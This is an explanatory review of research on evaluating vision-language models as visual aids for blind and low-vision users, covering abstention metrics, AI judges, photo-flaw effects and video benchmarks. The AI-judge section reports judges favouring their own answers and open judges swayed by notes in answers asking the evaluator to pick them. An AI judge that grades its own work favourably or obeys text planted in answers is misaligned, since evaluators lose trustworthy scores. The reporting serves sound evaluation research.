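Sometimes a tool abstains, meaning that it says it cannot or will not answer. Evaluators then need more than one number. If users ask *N* questions, and the tool answers *A* of them and gets *C* right, then:

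coverage = *A* / *N*

accuracy over all questions = *C* / *N*

accuracy over answered questions = *C* / *A*

Accuracy over all questions equals coverage multiplied by accuracy over answered questions. Suppose one tool answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right, so its accuracy is 70% by either measure. A second tool answers 80 and gets 64 right. Its coverage is 80%, and its accuracy is 64% over all questions and 80% over those it answered. The second tool gives fewer correct answers than the first, but it gives 16 wrong answers instead of 30. It would be the better choice for reading the dose on a medicine bottle, though the first tool might be more useful for choosing a shirt.

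Either accuracy figure can mislead on its own. Accuracy over all questions counts an abstention as a wrong answer, so a model always scores at least as well by guessing as by abstaining. Accuracy over answered questions excludes abstentions, so a model could score 100% by answering one easy question correctly and declining the rest.

One solution is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points, then an answer with a probability *p* of being correct earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 1, answering scores better than abstaining on average when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. If *k* is 9, which might suit medicine labels, the answer has to be more than 90% likely to be correct.

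Whether a model should abstain also depends on the photo. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues first decided whether each question was answerable, meaning that the photo held enough visual evidence to answer it. In their example, a photo of a cat can show whether the cat is awake but not what emotion it feels. They coded the correctness of responses only for answerable questions. Abstaining on those leaves the user without information that was in the photo, whereas abstaining is the right response to an unanswerable question.

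They also separated abstentions from technical faults, where the system gave no response, and from replies that ignored the question and described something else. All three leave the user without an answer, but a user may not notice that a fluent reply has skipped her question. Counting ignored questions as answered raises the reported coverage and lowers the reported accuracy over answered questions.

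Word-overlap metrics are bad at scoring refusals to answer. *A Multi-Modal Foundation Model to Assist People with Blindness and Low Vision* (2023) tested a model on 4,319 VizWiz questions and scored the answers with BLEU-1, which counts only single-word matches. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 34.27 on ordinary open questions and 8.53 on unanswerable ones. It may have made up answers to the latter, or it may have declined them without using the expected word, "unanswerable". "I can't read the label" has no words in common with "unanswerable", so BLEU-1 gives it the same score as an invented answer.

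### Using a VLM as the judge

Scoring thousands of descriptions by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use a VLM instead. Garg and colleagues decided against this because earlier work suggested that AI judges can be too lenient with slightly wrong descriptions, such as "Diet Coke" for Coke Zero.

*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably seven AI models judge answers meant for blind and low-vision (BLV) people. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five smaller open models. The 312,365 test cases were built from 10,595 questions and answers about short videos of outdoor walks, indoor scenes and hands handling objects. Because the tests used videos, the results may not carry over exactly to single photos.

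For the main test, the researchers listed 12 types of failure, including misread text, missing evidence, contradictions and unsafe advice. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite good answers to contain one failure each. The judge then received images from the video, the question, the altered answer and the list, and could select up to two failures. Its verdict counted as correct if it included the planted failure.

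GPT-5.4 did best, identifying 52.6% of the planted failures with two tries at each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified 45.9% and the best open model 24.6%, while picking two failures at random would give about 17%. When an answer contained two failures, GPT-5.4 named both 20.6% of the time. A few misses may be due to errors in the test, because two of the researchers checked 200 altered answers and found the intended failure in only 94.8% of them.

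Naming a failure is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so the 52.6% does not mean that GPT-5.4 can tell a good answer from a bad one only half the time. In another test, the judges compared an original answer with its damaged version. They saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, to reveal any habit of picking the first answer. GPT-5.4 chose the original both times in 65.4% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

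Missing evidence was among the hardest failures to detect, even for the two strongest judges. A judge can check a false statement against the picture, but to spot an omission it has to work out what the answer should have included. Automatic judges are therefore weak on the kind of error that product users in the survey reported most often.

The judges also favoured their own answers. When GPT-5.4 compared its own answer with the dataset's reference answer, it chose its own, whichever came first, in 94.2% of pairs and the reference in 1.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently chose its own in 73.3%. Some of this preference may be justified, because a strong model can write a better answer than the reference, and the test cannot separate better answers from favoured ones. Length does not explain GPT-5.4's preference, since it rarely preferred a padded version of the same answer. Even so, a high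 score that a model gives its own descriptions is weak evidence that they are good.

Three of the open judges were also biased toward padding. They preferred the padded version in more than half of the pairs, and one of them did so in 80.3%. Zhao and colleagues also added notes to some answers, such as a request that the evaluator select that answer. The open judges chose the answers with these notes in 33.5% to 60.4% of pairs, compared with less than 10% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

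The researchers trained one open model on 10,000 examples from their test set, but its accuracy hardly changed. They then built VIA-Judge-Agent, which splits the judging into steps. The judge first checks whether the answer is too long or cut off. Other programs then find the objects in the video and estimate where they are and how far away. The judge uses this evidence to check for errors in the answer's descriptions, reasoning and advice, and reports the two failures with the highest confidence scores.

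VIA-Judge-Agent raised accuracy on single failures by an average of 4.6 points across the two judges tested. GPT-5.4 scored between 49% and 57% on the three sets of videos without the extra steps and between 53% and 59% with them, so it still missed more than 40% of the planted failures. The extra steps also increased the time needed to judge one answer from about 13.5 seconds to between 64 and 124 seconds.

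Better judging led to better answers. Two of the researchers compared models' original answers with versions the models rewrote using feedback. They preferred the rewritten versions more often when the feedback came from VIA-Judge-Agent than when it was ordinary feedback, by 15 percentage points on average. The rewritten answers' BLEU scores stayed below 0.02, which shows how poorly BLEU measures the quality of long answers.

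Two blind or low-vision people each compared 20 pairs of rewritten answers. They preferred the answers based on VIA-Judge-Agent's feedback in 67.5% of comparisons and those based on ordinary feedback in 17.5%. They judged whether the answers sounded clear, helpful and safe, and the study did not ask them to check the answers against the video. Because there were only two participants, these results are a first indication at most.

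### A score based on BLV people's preferences

*Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025) introduces VL-Guide-S, a score for descriptions that help people find their way on foot. The researchers first asked six blind and low-vision people to rate descriptions of street scenes for fear, usefulness for taking action, sufficiency, conciseness and overall quality. The participants preferred a short overview followed by details, and distances in metres or steps rather than general warnings about cars. They differed on how much detail they wanted.

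The researchers turned these preferences into seven criteria, including direction, distance, safety and hallucination, and asked 25 sighted people to score descriptions on them. Hallucination and sufficiency have separate scores, so a true description can lose points for leaving too much out, unlike in the rubric that only counts hallucinations. Kim and colleagues then trained a VLM to predict such scores. Its scores matched human ratings more closely than those of earlier automatic judges, and it ran much faster than judges that generate written verdicts.

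VL-Guide-S only partly measures what BLV people prefer. Their views shaped the criteria, but sighted people scored the test set, and another AI model, GPT-4o mini, scored part of the training data. It is also a poor fit for blurred photos, such as one of a can of pears, because Kim and colleagues used street scenes that their annotators could see clearly. They avoided VizWiz because they thought its poor-quality photos did not reflect modern cameras. They also dropped the rating for fear from the larger study, because sighted annotators cannot judge how a description would make a blind pedestrian feel. The annotators instead checked whether the description missed a hazard or made something up.

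## How flawed photos change a model's accuracy

Garg and colleagues used their strict rubric to test how much image-quality flaws affect the accuracy of four VLMs. Two open models, Molmo 72B and Llama 3.2 90B, and two commercial ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, each described the same 1,859 VizWiz photos of household products, 729 with no flaws and 1,130 with at least one. The four researchers who marked the 7,436 descriptions had agreed closely on a shared sample, so the results probably depend little on who did the marking.

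### Choosing and sorting the photos

The team started with 23,431 VizWiz photos, each already captioned and labeled for flaws by five crowd workers. They kept the 14,398 that contained text and that at least three workers could describe. They required text because most of the product photos had some.

A photo counted as clean if at least four workers saw no flaws and no flaw got more than one vote. It counted as flawed if at least four workers ticked the same flaw. These rules gave 2,599 clean photos and 5,432 flawed ones. The researchers then reviewed both groups and kept the photos that showed one packaged product they could identify with confidence. They also removed clean photos with even slight blur or lens flare.

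All four models got the same instructions. They had to name the product's type, brand and variety for a BLV user and describe features such as its colour and shape. They also had to avoid mentioning blur or saying that an object was partly out of view.

### Accuracy with each kind of flaw

| Flaws in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
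| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Bad framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
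| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

The "any" row also includes 87 photos with rarer flaws, such as bad lighting or an obstruction, alone or in combination.

GPT-4.1 got 11 of the clean photos wrong (1.5%) and 284 of the flawed ones (25%). In the slides for their talk, Garg and colleagues report an error rate of about 17% on photos with one flaw and 30% on photos with several. Photos with several flaws made up 59% of the flawed group.

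Molmo got five more clean photos right than Llama, but Llama got 90 more flawed photos right. Rotation explains much of Llama's lead on flawed photos. In photos whose only flaw was rotation, Llama identified 39 of the 55 products and Molmo identified only 19. A developer who compared the models only on clean photos would see a near tie, but by these figures Llama is the better choice for anyone with flaws in more than about 8% of their photos.

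Some of the other differences are too small to rely on. On photos with both blur and rotation, Gemini gave 50 correct answers and GPT-4.1 gave 43. The rotation group has only 55 photos, so GPT-4.1's true accuracy on such photos could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 95%.

Many of the wrong descriptions were specific and believable. One photo showed a blue 12-pack of soda with the word "Zero" visible and the brand name cut off. It was Sprite Zero, but GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero and the other three models called it Pepsi. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as Dole strawberries in syrup and mentioned a picture of strawberries on the label.

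A small change in the photo can also change the answer. All four models failed on a blurred, sideways photo of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, with half of the first letter outside the frame. In a second photo, still blurred and sideways, the user had moved the camera slightly and the whole name was visible. Three of the four models got that one right, including the "maximum strength" on the label.

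### What the regression adds

Flaws often occur together, so it is hard to tell from a table how much each one contributes. Garg and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, a statistical method that predicts the probability of a correct description from the flaws in the photo. The method works with odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so a model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1.

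Their main regression combined the results of all four models. For GPT-4.1, and a photo with blur, bad framing or both, it comes down to:

log(odds) = 3.64 − 2.14 × blur − 1.86 × framing + 1.19 × blur × framing

Blur and framing are each 1 if the photo has the flaw and 0 otherwise. The last term applies only when the photo has both flaws. The prediction is for a product without a rounded label or a large panel of text.

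| Photo | log(odds) | Odds | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.64 | 38 to 1 | 97% |
| Bad framing | 1.78 | 5.9 to 1 | 86% |
| Blur | 1.50 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Blur and bad framing | 0.83 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |

Garg and colleagues report that blur reduced the odds of a correct description by 88%, bad framing by 84.5% and rotation by 79.5%. Accuracy can fall much less than the odds do. Blur cuts GPT-4.1's odds from 38 to 4.5, but its predicted accuracy falls only from 97% to 82%. When a model is nearly always right, its odds are very high and can shrink a lot before it makes many mistakes. For a model that was right half the time, the same fall in odds would cut accuracy from 50% to about 11%.

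A bigger fall in a model's odds of being correct does not always mean a bigger loss for the user. Garg and colleagues ran a separate regression for each model and found that blur reduced the odds by 93.8% for GPT-4.1 and 84.3% for Llama. In the same regressions, blur lowered predicted accuracy from 98% to 79% for GPT-4.1 and from 86% to 48% for Llama, so a Llama user would notice blur far more.

The last term in the formula is positive because two flaws together did less damage than their separate effects would suggest. Without that term, the main regression would predict 41% accuracy for photos with both blur and bad framing, but GPT-4.1 got 71% of those photos right. Garg and colleagues suggest that once a photo is bad enough, further flaws make little difference. The selection of photos may also contribute, because a photo with two flaws stayed in the test only if people could still identify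 the product, which probably excluded the worst combinations.

The regressions use photos that people happened to take, so clean and flawed photos may differ in ways other than the flaws. For example, a small or awkwardly shaped package may be both more likely to come out blurred and harder for a model to identify. The main regression also treats the 7,436 descriptions as independent, although each photo appears four times, which probably makes its estimates look more certain than they are.

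### From test accuracy to deployment accuracy

An estimate of deployment accuracy weights a model's accuracy on each type of photo by how often users send that type:

deployment accuracy = sum over photo types of (share of photos × accuracy on that type)

In the product test, 61% of the photos were flawed. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 98.5% on the unflawed photos and 74.9% on the flawed ones, which gives about 84% overall. Before the researchers removed photos that did not show a single identifiable product, 68% of the sorted photos were flawed (5,432 of 8,031). With that share and the same two accuracies, GPT-4.1's estimated overall accuracy is about 82.5%.

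| Model | Accuracy if 61% of photos are flawed | Accuracy if 68% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61% | 58% |
| Molmo 72B | 56% | 52.5% |

Both shares come from the sorting rules, so neither is the true one. The rules left out 6,367 of the 14,398 photos that had text and that most workers could describe. For those photos, the workers disagreed about the flaws, or only two or three of them ticked the same flaw. The flawed share would be 38% if all the omitted photos were clean and 82% if all were flawed. GPT-4.1's accuracy would then be between 79% and 90%, assuming it is as accurate on the other photos in this group as on the product photos.

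The true share of flawed photos also differs from person to person and from one phone to another. Blur, for instance, was far rarer in the diary photos of Gonzalez and colleagues than in VizWiz. Accuracy depends on the kind of flaw too. If 60% of a GPT-4.1 user's photos are flawed, the formula gives an accuracy of about 90% when those photos are only badly framed, and about 74% when they are both blurred and rotated.

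### How the choice of photos affects the result

Garg and colleagues left out the photos that most workers could not describe. Models would probably do very badly on these photos, so omitting them narrowed the accuracy gap between clean and flawed photos. The omitted photos make up about 9% of VizWiz. If GPT-4.1 identified nothing in them, the 82.5% estimate would drop to about 75%.

The way the study selected photos also widened the gap. The clean group contained only photos with no visible distortion, and the flawed group only those in which at least four workers agreed on a flaw. A slightly blurred photo, which is probably common in daily use, could fall into neither group. Accuracy on slightly flawed photos is probably somewhere between the results for the two groups.

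The researchers also recorded each flaw only as present or absent, because the number of workers who ticked "blur" measures how many noticed it, and a photo with five votes is not necessarily blurrier than one with two. As a result, the test cannot measure how much blur it takes for a model to start making mistakes. The workers' votes on rotation had proved unreliable, so two researchers instead checked whether the product was turned by more than 45 degrees.

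VizWiz photos and their captions have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training. That would inflate their scores, though it is hard to say whether clean or flawed photos would benefit more. Researchers could check this for Molmo, because its developers have published its training data. Garg and colleagues suspect that all four models learned mostly from sharp pictures and never learned to handle blur. They used VizWiz because it consists of real photos by blind people and already had flaw labels. The photos are also old, and newer phones probably produce less blur.

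The test covers only packaged products, mostly American ones. The researchers chose products because respondents to their survey strongly wanted to identify the ones they had photographed. They excluded printed papers, books, money, clothing and photos of rooms because they could not easily verify what many of these showed, though they acknowledge that such photos matter in real life. Reading a letter is one of the things people most often want from these tools, and the 74.9% figure gives little indication of how well GPT-4.1 would do it. The researchers also could not reliably check expiry dates or ingredient lists, which many BLV people want to know.

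The rubric did not separate wrong answers from answers that expressed uncertainty. One photo showed the pink lid of a Yoplait yogurt with a white ribbon on it. GPT-4.1 described the lid and the ribbon but misidentified the item as an aluminium can, and added that it could not identify the brand. Gemini described the same lid as a Godiva chocolate. Both descriptions counted as incorrect, although a user given GPT-4.1's would at least know to take another picture.

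The instruction not to mention blur probably made such admissions rarer. In their test of AI judges, Zhao and colleagues list giving a definite answer about a blurred or ambiguous image as a failure. A product like Be My AI, which can ask for a new photo, might give fewer wrong answers than these models did, although it would also answer fewer questions. The scoring scheme in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), a study of scientific figures, would separate these outcomes. After blurring one part of a figure, the study records whether the model admitted that something was unreadable, whether it gave a specific answer anyway, and whether that answer was correct.

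### Earlier tests on other systems

Older systems had a similar gap. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023), Massiceti and colleagues tested how well 25 versions of CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, recognised objects. CLIP's accuracy was on average 15.0 percentage points lower on two sets of images from blind and low-vision people than on two sets from the web, one of which was MS COCO. The gap ranged from 6.7 to 22.8 points, and larger versions generally had smaller gaps.

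Accuracy depended on the type of object as well as on flaws in the photo. On clean images from ORBIT, a set of objects recorded by BLV people, CLIP recognised 58.9% of ordinary objects and 41.8% of objects connected with disability. In cluttered scenes, the figures were 50.9% and 25.8%. The product test could not show this difference because it included only packaged goods. Someone who often photographs assistive equipment might get worse results than the reweighting formula predicts, even with perfect photos.

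Sun, Granquist and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation and Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Vision Aids*, tested how well Seeing AI and the OrCam MyEye 1, a portable reading device, read printed text. Both read more than 95% of the text correctly on flat, plain documents. On curved surfaces with formatted text, such as a label might have, accuracy was between 13% and 57%. Seven people with visual impairments also tried both aids on reading tasks, completing 71% with the OrCam and 55% with Seeing AI. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance.

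Curved labels caused far less trouble in the product test. GPT-4.1 identified 98.8% of clean products with rounded labels and 98.3% of those with neither a rounded label nor a large text panel. Newer models may be better at reading curved text, but the tasks also differed. A few large words on the front of a can are usually enough to identify it, whereas reading the cooking instructions means following small print around the side. One survey respondent complained that a tool would not read all the instructions on rounded bottles, such as eye drop bottles.

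Large panels of text, such as nutrition labels, reduced the odds of a correct description by 43.5% in the main regression. GPT-4.1 was hardly affected, but Molmo's accuracy on clean photos fell from 87% to 73%. In one case Molmo read the word "organics" on a carton of O Organics almond milk and named another brand, Horizon Organic.

### Tests of newer models

Researchers have mostly tested the models of late 2026 on other kinds of images, so it is unclear how much these models would improve on GPT-4.1's 74.9%. Some of these tests cover problems that BLV users face, such as small print photographed from too far away.

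In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. Online services often shrink a large photo before the model sees it. For example, Claude receives a typical 12-megapixel phone photo, which is 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, at 2,212 by 1,659. Vohra and Xu asked the models to read random five-character codes printed at different sizes on a grey background. On an image about the size of a phone photo, capital letters had to be 6.5 pixels high for Sonnet to read the code half the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 7.5 pixels, and Claude Haiku 5.5 needed 8.1.

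The thresholds limit how far the phone can be from the print. If a photo covers a strip of counter one metre wide, each millimetre takes up four pixels, and capital letters 1.5 mm high take up six. All three models would fail on such print more than half the time, even in a sharp photo. If the user moves closer so that the photo covers 40 cm, the letters are 15 pixels high and easily readable. The codes in the test were crisp black letters on white, so blur would raise the thresholds.

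An app can recover some of the lost detail without asking for another photo. Vohra and Xu asked the models 601 questions about small objects in large photos. When they cut each photo into up to nine overlapping tiles and sent the tiles along with an overview, the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models rose by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points. Tiling helps only when the service has shrunk the photo. It can't recover detail lost because the user's hand moved, since the original photo doesn't contain that detail.

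The models also responded differently when a detail was lost. About half the time, the Claude and Gemini models answered that they could not tell. The Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% for the Claude models.

In the eye test, the models rarely gave a reading for a code that was far too small. Random codes contain no clues to guess from, but real photos usually contain some. A blue box with "Zero" on it suggests Pepsi, so a model may name the brand without having read it. Tests with meaningless text could therefore make a model seem more cautious than it would be on real photos.

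Models are also poor at predicting how much a flaw will lower their accuracy. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), researchers asked models how much their accuracy would fall as images got worse, then added blur, noise and obstructions at five levels. Nearly all of the 25 open models in this part of the test predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, but 23 of them overestimated the fall. The average fall in the other models' accuracy was a better predictor of a model's actual fall than its own estimate. An app that relied on the model's own estimate might ask for new photos too often.

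Camera movement also affects programs that only read text. *Evaluating OCR Performance for Assistive Technology* (2026) tested several of them by comparing their output with the correct text character by character. Accuracy fell as the person carrying the camera walked faster and as the viewing angle widened. Unlike the product test, this experiment deliberately varied speed and angle, so it is better evidence that they cause errors.

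### What better photos could achieve

The results by flaw allow a rough estimate of how accuracy would change if a tool removed one flaw from every photo. The estimate assumes that a blurred and badly framed photo, once sharpened, would give the same accuracy as other badly framed photos. It leaves the 87 photos with rarer flaws unchanged.

| Flawed photos | GPT-4.1 | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|
| As taken | 75% | 36% |
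| Without blur | 84% | 46% |
| Without bad framing | 80% | 49% |
| Without rotation | 78% | 46% |

Removing any one flaw would leave GPT-4.1 well short of its 98.5% accuracy on clean photos, because most flawed photos have more than one. Correcting rotation would help GPT-4.1 the least, but it could be the easiest fix because software could turn the photo automatically. The same correction would raise Molmo's accuracy by about ten points.

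Some tools try to improve the framing while the user is aiming the camera. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) describes a prototype that helps blind people photograph things they want to sell online. It looks for the object ten times a second and tells the user where it is on a grid of nine squares. In a test with only four blind or low-vision people, the object ended up an average of 46 pixels from the centre of the photo, compared with 123 pixels for Seeing AI and 127 for an iPad's ordinary camera. The researchers measured only centring, and a well-centred photo can still be blurred, so it is unclear how many more descriptions would have been correct.

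Camera guidance for blind users is older than VLMs. Vázquez and Steinfeld tested sound and visual cues for aiming a camera at problems in public transport, such as barriers for disabled passengers. *An Assisted Photography Framework to Help Visually Impaired Users* reports that blind participants using the cues took pictures about as good as those low-vision participants took without help. The study judged quality with a model of image composition, which again does not measure whether a description would be right.

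A VLM can also give advice after a photo is taken, but early ones did this badly. *VIAssist* (2024) tested GPT-4V, an early vision version of GPT-4, on photos in which the text the user wanted was partly or entirely out of the frame. It told the user to raise the camera if the text was higher up and lower it if the text was lower down, which is useless to someone who can't see where the text is. In *Right this way*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) created a set of questions labelled by people to test whether VLMs can say how to adjust a photo that lacks the answer. They also developed a way to generate training examples automatically, which they say could bring models closer to human performance.

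Warning users about bad photos requires a reliable way to detect them. Chiu and colleagues tried five existing programs that score image quality and found that none could separate recognisable VizWiz photos from unrecognisable ones. They suggest this is partly because researchers commonly build such programs using artificial distortions, which look different from the flaws in real photos. The same concern applies to Garg and colleagues' proposal to train models on clean product photos with blur or bad framing added by computer. They recommend also testing on real photos from users.

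Garg and colleagues also suggest repairing photos before a model describes them, for example by having software fill in the part of a label outside the frame. This could help with a familiar logo, but the software would be guessing. If it completed the blue soda box as Pepsi, the VLM would read a brand name that was not in the photo. Another suggestion is that models describe only what they are sure of, such as "a 12-pack of zero-sugar soda, brand not visible". Telling a model to decline when unsure is not enough. In earlier work that Garg and colleagues cite, the best such prompt reached an accuracy of only 0.78 on questions about similarly poor photos.

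They argue that developers should put more effort into improving the models than into teaching people to take better photos. Some survey respondents had other disabilities that made it hard to hold a phone still or turn it to a particular angle, so even perfect advice about aiming the camera would not give them a sharp photo.

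## Newer test sets recorded by blind people, and what a fixed test set leaves out

The VizWiz photos are more than ten years old, and each shows a single moment. Since 2025, researchers have built several new tests from videos recorded by blind and low-vision people. The videos differ in who filmed them and why, and each research team wrote its own scoring rule.

### VisAssist

For *VisAssist*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 13,413 clips from visually impaired volunteers. In each clip, a volunteer filmed for up to 15 seconds while asking a question aloud, for example to find an object or read some text. At least two annotators answered each question, and a third settled any conflict. If the clip did not show what the volunteer needed, the annotators added advice such as moving the camera slightly to the left.

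About 90% of the clips show the answer, whereas 71% of the VizWiz questions were answerable. A clip contains many frames, so the answer has more chances to appear. Gao and colleagues also told the volunteers what kinds of tasks to film, and some volunteers got immediate feedback on a clip and filmed again.

An AI judge marks each answer from 0 to 5 for correctness, detail and spatial understanding, and a model's score is the average of the three. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 3.30, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 2.86 and GPT-4o with 2.76. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.45 on questions involving colour but only 2.54 on those involving depth, such as how far away something was.

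Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.36 on clips that showed the answer and 2.48 on clips filmed from too far away. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, scored 2.37 and 2.24 on the same two groups, but scored higher, 2.79, on clips filmed from too close. Few clips were filmed from the wrong distance, so chance may explain part of this. The groups also test different skills, because the right response to an unreadable clip is often to say that the answer is not visible.

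### EgoBlind

*EgoBlind* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses videos that blind people had already posted on sites such as Bilibili and TikTok. The researchers cut 478 long videos into 1,329 clips averaging 40 seconds. The people in the videos asked only 541 usable questions, often to a sighted companion, so the researchers had GPT-4o write 16,560 more in the role of a blind user.

Sighted reviewers cut these questions to 5,080 and edited most of them. The researchers then asked 111 blind volunteers to rate about 1,500 questions by how likely a blind person would be to ask them in that situation. The volunteers also suggested about 300 new questions. The final set has 5,311 questions.

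Students wrote up to four reference answers for each question, and GPT-4o mini marks a model's answer as correct if it matches any of them. GPT-4o scored highest among the models, with 59.3%, while three university students who had not worked on the answers scored 87.4%. GPT-4o nearly matched the students on questions about how to use appliances and other tools (66.4% against 70.4%). It was far behind them on social questions, such as who was talking to the user (47.2% against 94.7%).

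All the models failed when a blind man standing on a bridge asked how to get to the nearest bridge. Some answered that they did not know, and others gave directions or suggested taking a boat.

### VIABench

*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 761 first-person videos totalling 46.9 hours. Visually impaired people had posted 530 of them online. Sighted annotators filmed the other 231, imitating the behaviour they had seen in the real videos, because the researchers found little footage of blind people following step-by-step instructions.

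| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-5's score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | Warn the user about obstacles, steps and the like without being asked | 21.9 |
| Questions | Answer a question using only the video up to that moment | 62.9 |
| Guided interaction | Give instructions, turn by turn, until the user has finished a task | 51.7 |

For questions and guided interaction, GPT-5 compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it from 0 to 1. The score is the average mark multiplied by 100.

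For reminders, annotators marked the period in which each warning would be useful. For an obstacle, this runs from the earliest moment the user should hear about it to the last moment when they could still avoid it. A model that stays silent during this period gets 0 for the event. If it gives a warning, GPT-5 marks the wording from 0 to 1:

reminder score = 100 × (sum of marks for the events caught) / (number of all events)

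A model scores 20 if it catches 40% of the events and averages 0.5 on them. The formula has no penalty for false alarms, so a model could score well while interrupting the user constantly. In practice, the models that spoke most often had poor wording. LiveCC, a model that comments on video as it plays, spoke at the right time for 75.8% of the events but scored only 3.1, because it mostly narrated the scene.

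GPT-5 had the highest overall score of any model, 28.8, although the plain average of its three task scores is 45.5. GPT-5's published figures fit a weighting of roughly 80% for reminders and 10% for each of the other two tasks, so its overall score mostly reflects how well it gives unprompted warnings. The open models' figures fit a weighting of about 90% for reminders, under which GPT-5 would score about 25 and still come first.

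GPT-5 also graded its own answers. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 27.1, is too small to rely on, because its successor, GPT-5.4, strongly preferred its own answers in the tests of AI judges described earlier.

### A test based on a user survey

Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) began *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* by surveying 106 people with visual impairments about their needs. Of these, 87% used AI as a visual assistant or would consider it. Participants listed the situations in which AI helped most and the problems they had met, then rated how likely they were to use it for particular tasks. Inaccurate answers were a major complaint, and participants often found it hard to check whether an answer was right.

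In Hildebrandt's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (2026), Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, says that no standard test captured what a visual aid needs to do. The team instead chose five tasks users had said they would use AI for, and added harder versions based on users' complaints. They left out navigation, which participants disagreed about. They tested 12 open models, though not every model on every task.

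| Task | Test material | Range of model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Describing photos | 500 VizWiz photos | 71–81 |
| | 324 VizWiz photos with culture-specific content | 47–77 |
| Answering questions about photos | VizWiz questions in English | 40–76% |
| | 500 VizWiz questions in 34 other languages | 17–45% |
| Reading Braille | Sentences drawn as images by a computer | 2–10, except one model with 74 |
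| Naming objects in videos | Everyday objects | 52–70% |
| | Assistive objects, such as a Braille display | 21–44% |
| Answering questions about videos | What things look like | 56–78% |
| | Where things are | 46–64% |
| | Things the video does not show | 8–18% |

The description scores come from a version of CLIPScore that also uses reference captions, so they are not percentages of correct descriptions. The Braille scores measure how closely the characters in a model's transcription match the original sentence. Another AI model judged the answers for the last two tasks. The videos came from ORBIT, the set of objects that BLV people recorded.

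The researchers read 100 captions of culture-specific photos from each of the two best models and found that about a third were accurate but too vague. A caption might mention a bird on a coin but not that the coin was a South Korean 500 won piece.

Models scored lowest on questions that the video did not contain enough information to answer. When someone asked what was written on a parcel in one such clip, a model replied "Amazon". After the researchers told the models to reply "Not enough information" when they could not answer, scores on these questions rose but stayed at or below 50% for most models. Some models also began to refuse questions they could have answered.

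The Braille failure was easier to fix. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 on computer-generated Braille, and its score rose from 8.5 to as much as 86.4. But they had distorted the images artificially, and a photo of raised dots on paper might be harder to read.

### Why a video score cannot be set beside a photo score

GPT-4o scored 59.3% on EgoBlind, 2.76 out of 5 on VisAssist and 25.2 out of 100 on VIABench. Only the EgoBlind score is a percentage of correct answers. The VisAssist score is an average, which could come from many mediocre answers or from a mix of perfect and useless ones. The VIABench score is based mostly on reminders, a task that no photo test includes.

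These test sets also use video instead of single photos. A shaky video may show an expiry date clearly for only a moment, so more frames can help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.30 on VisAssist with one frame per second and 2.86 with only the middle frame. On EgoBlind, GPT-4o lost just 1.1 percentage points when given only the frame from the moment of the question.

Neither of these single frames is equivalent to a photo, because the person did not choose to take a picture at that moment. The VisAssist clips are also only 448 by 448 pixels, about a sixtieth of the pixels in a 12-megapixel phone photo. A model might fail to read a label in such a clip but read it easily in a photo from the same phone. To compare photos with video fairly, researchers would have to ask people to photograph and film the same things and score all the answers by the same rule. None of these studies did this.

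### What a fixed test set is good for

Like VizWiz, all these tests use a fixed set of pictures and questions. Building such a set takes a lot of work, but researchers can then reuse it with little effort. EgoBlind took about ten months to build and needed nearly 200 volunteers and students. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) then used its videos in *PAVE* to test models they had trained, without asking blind people to film anything new. Long videos still cost money to process, and the VIABench researchers left the commercial models out of one comparison because it would have been too expensive.

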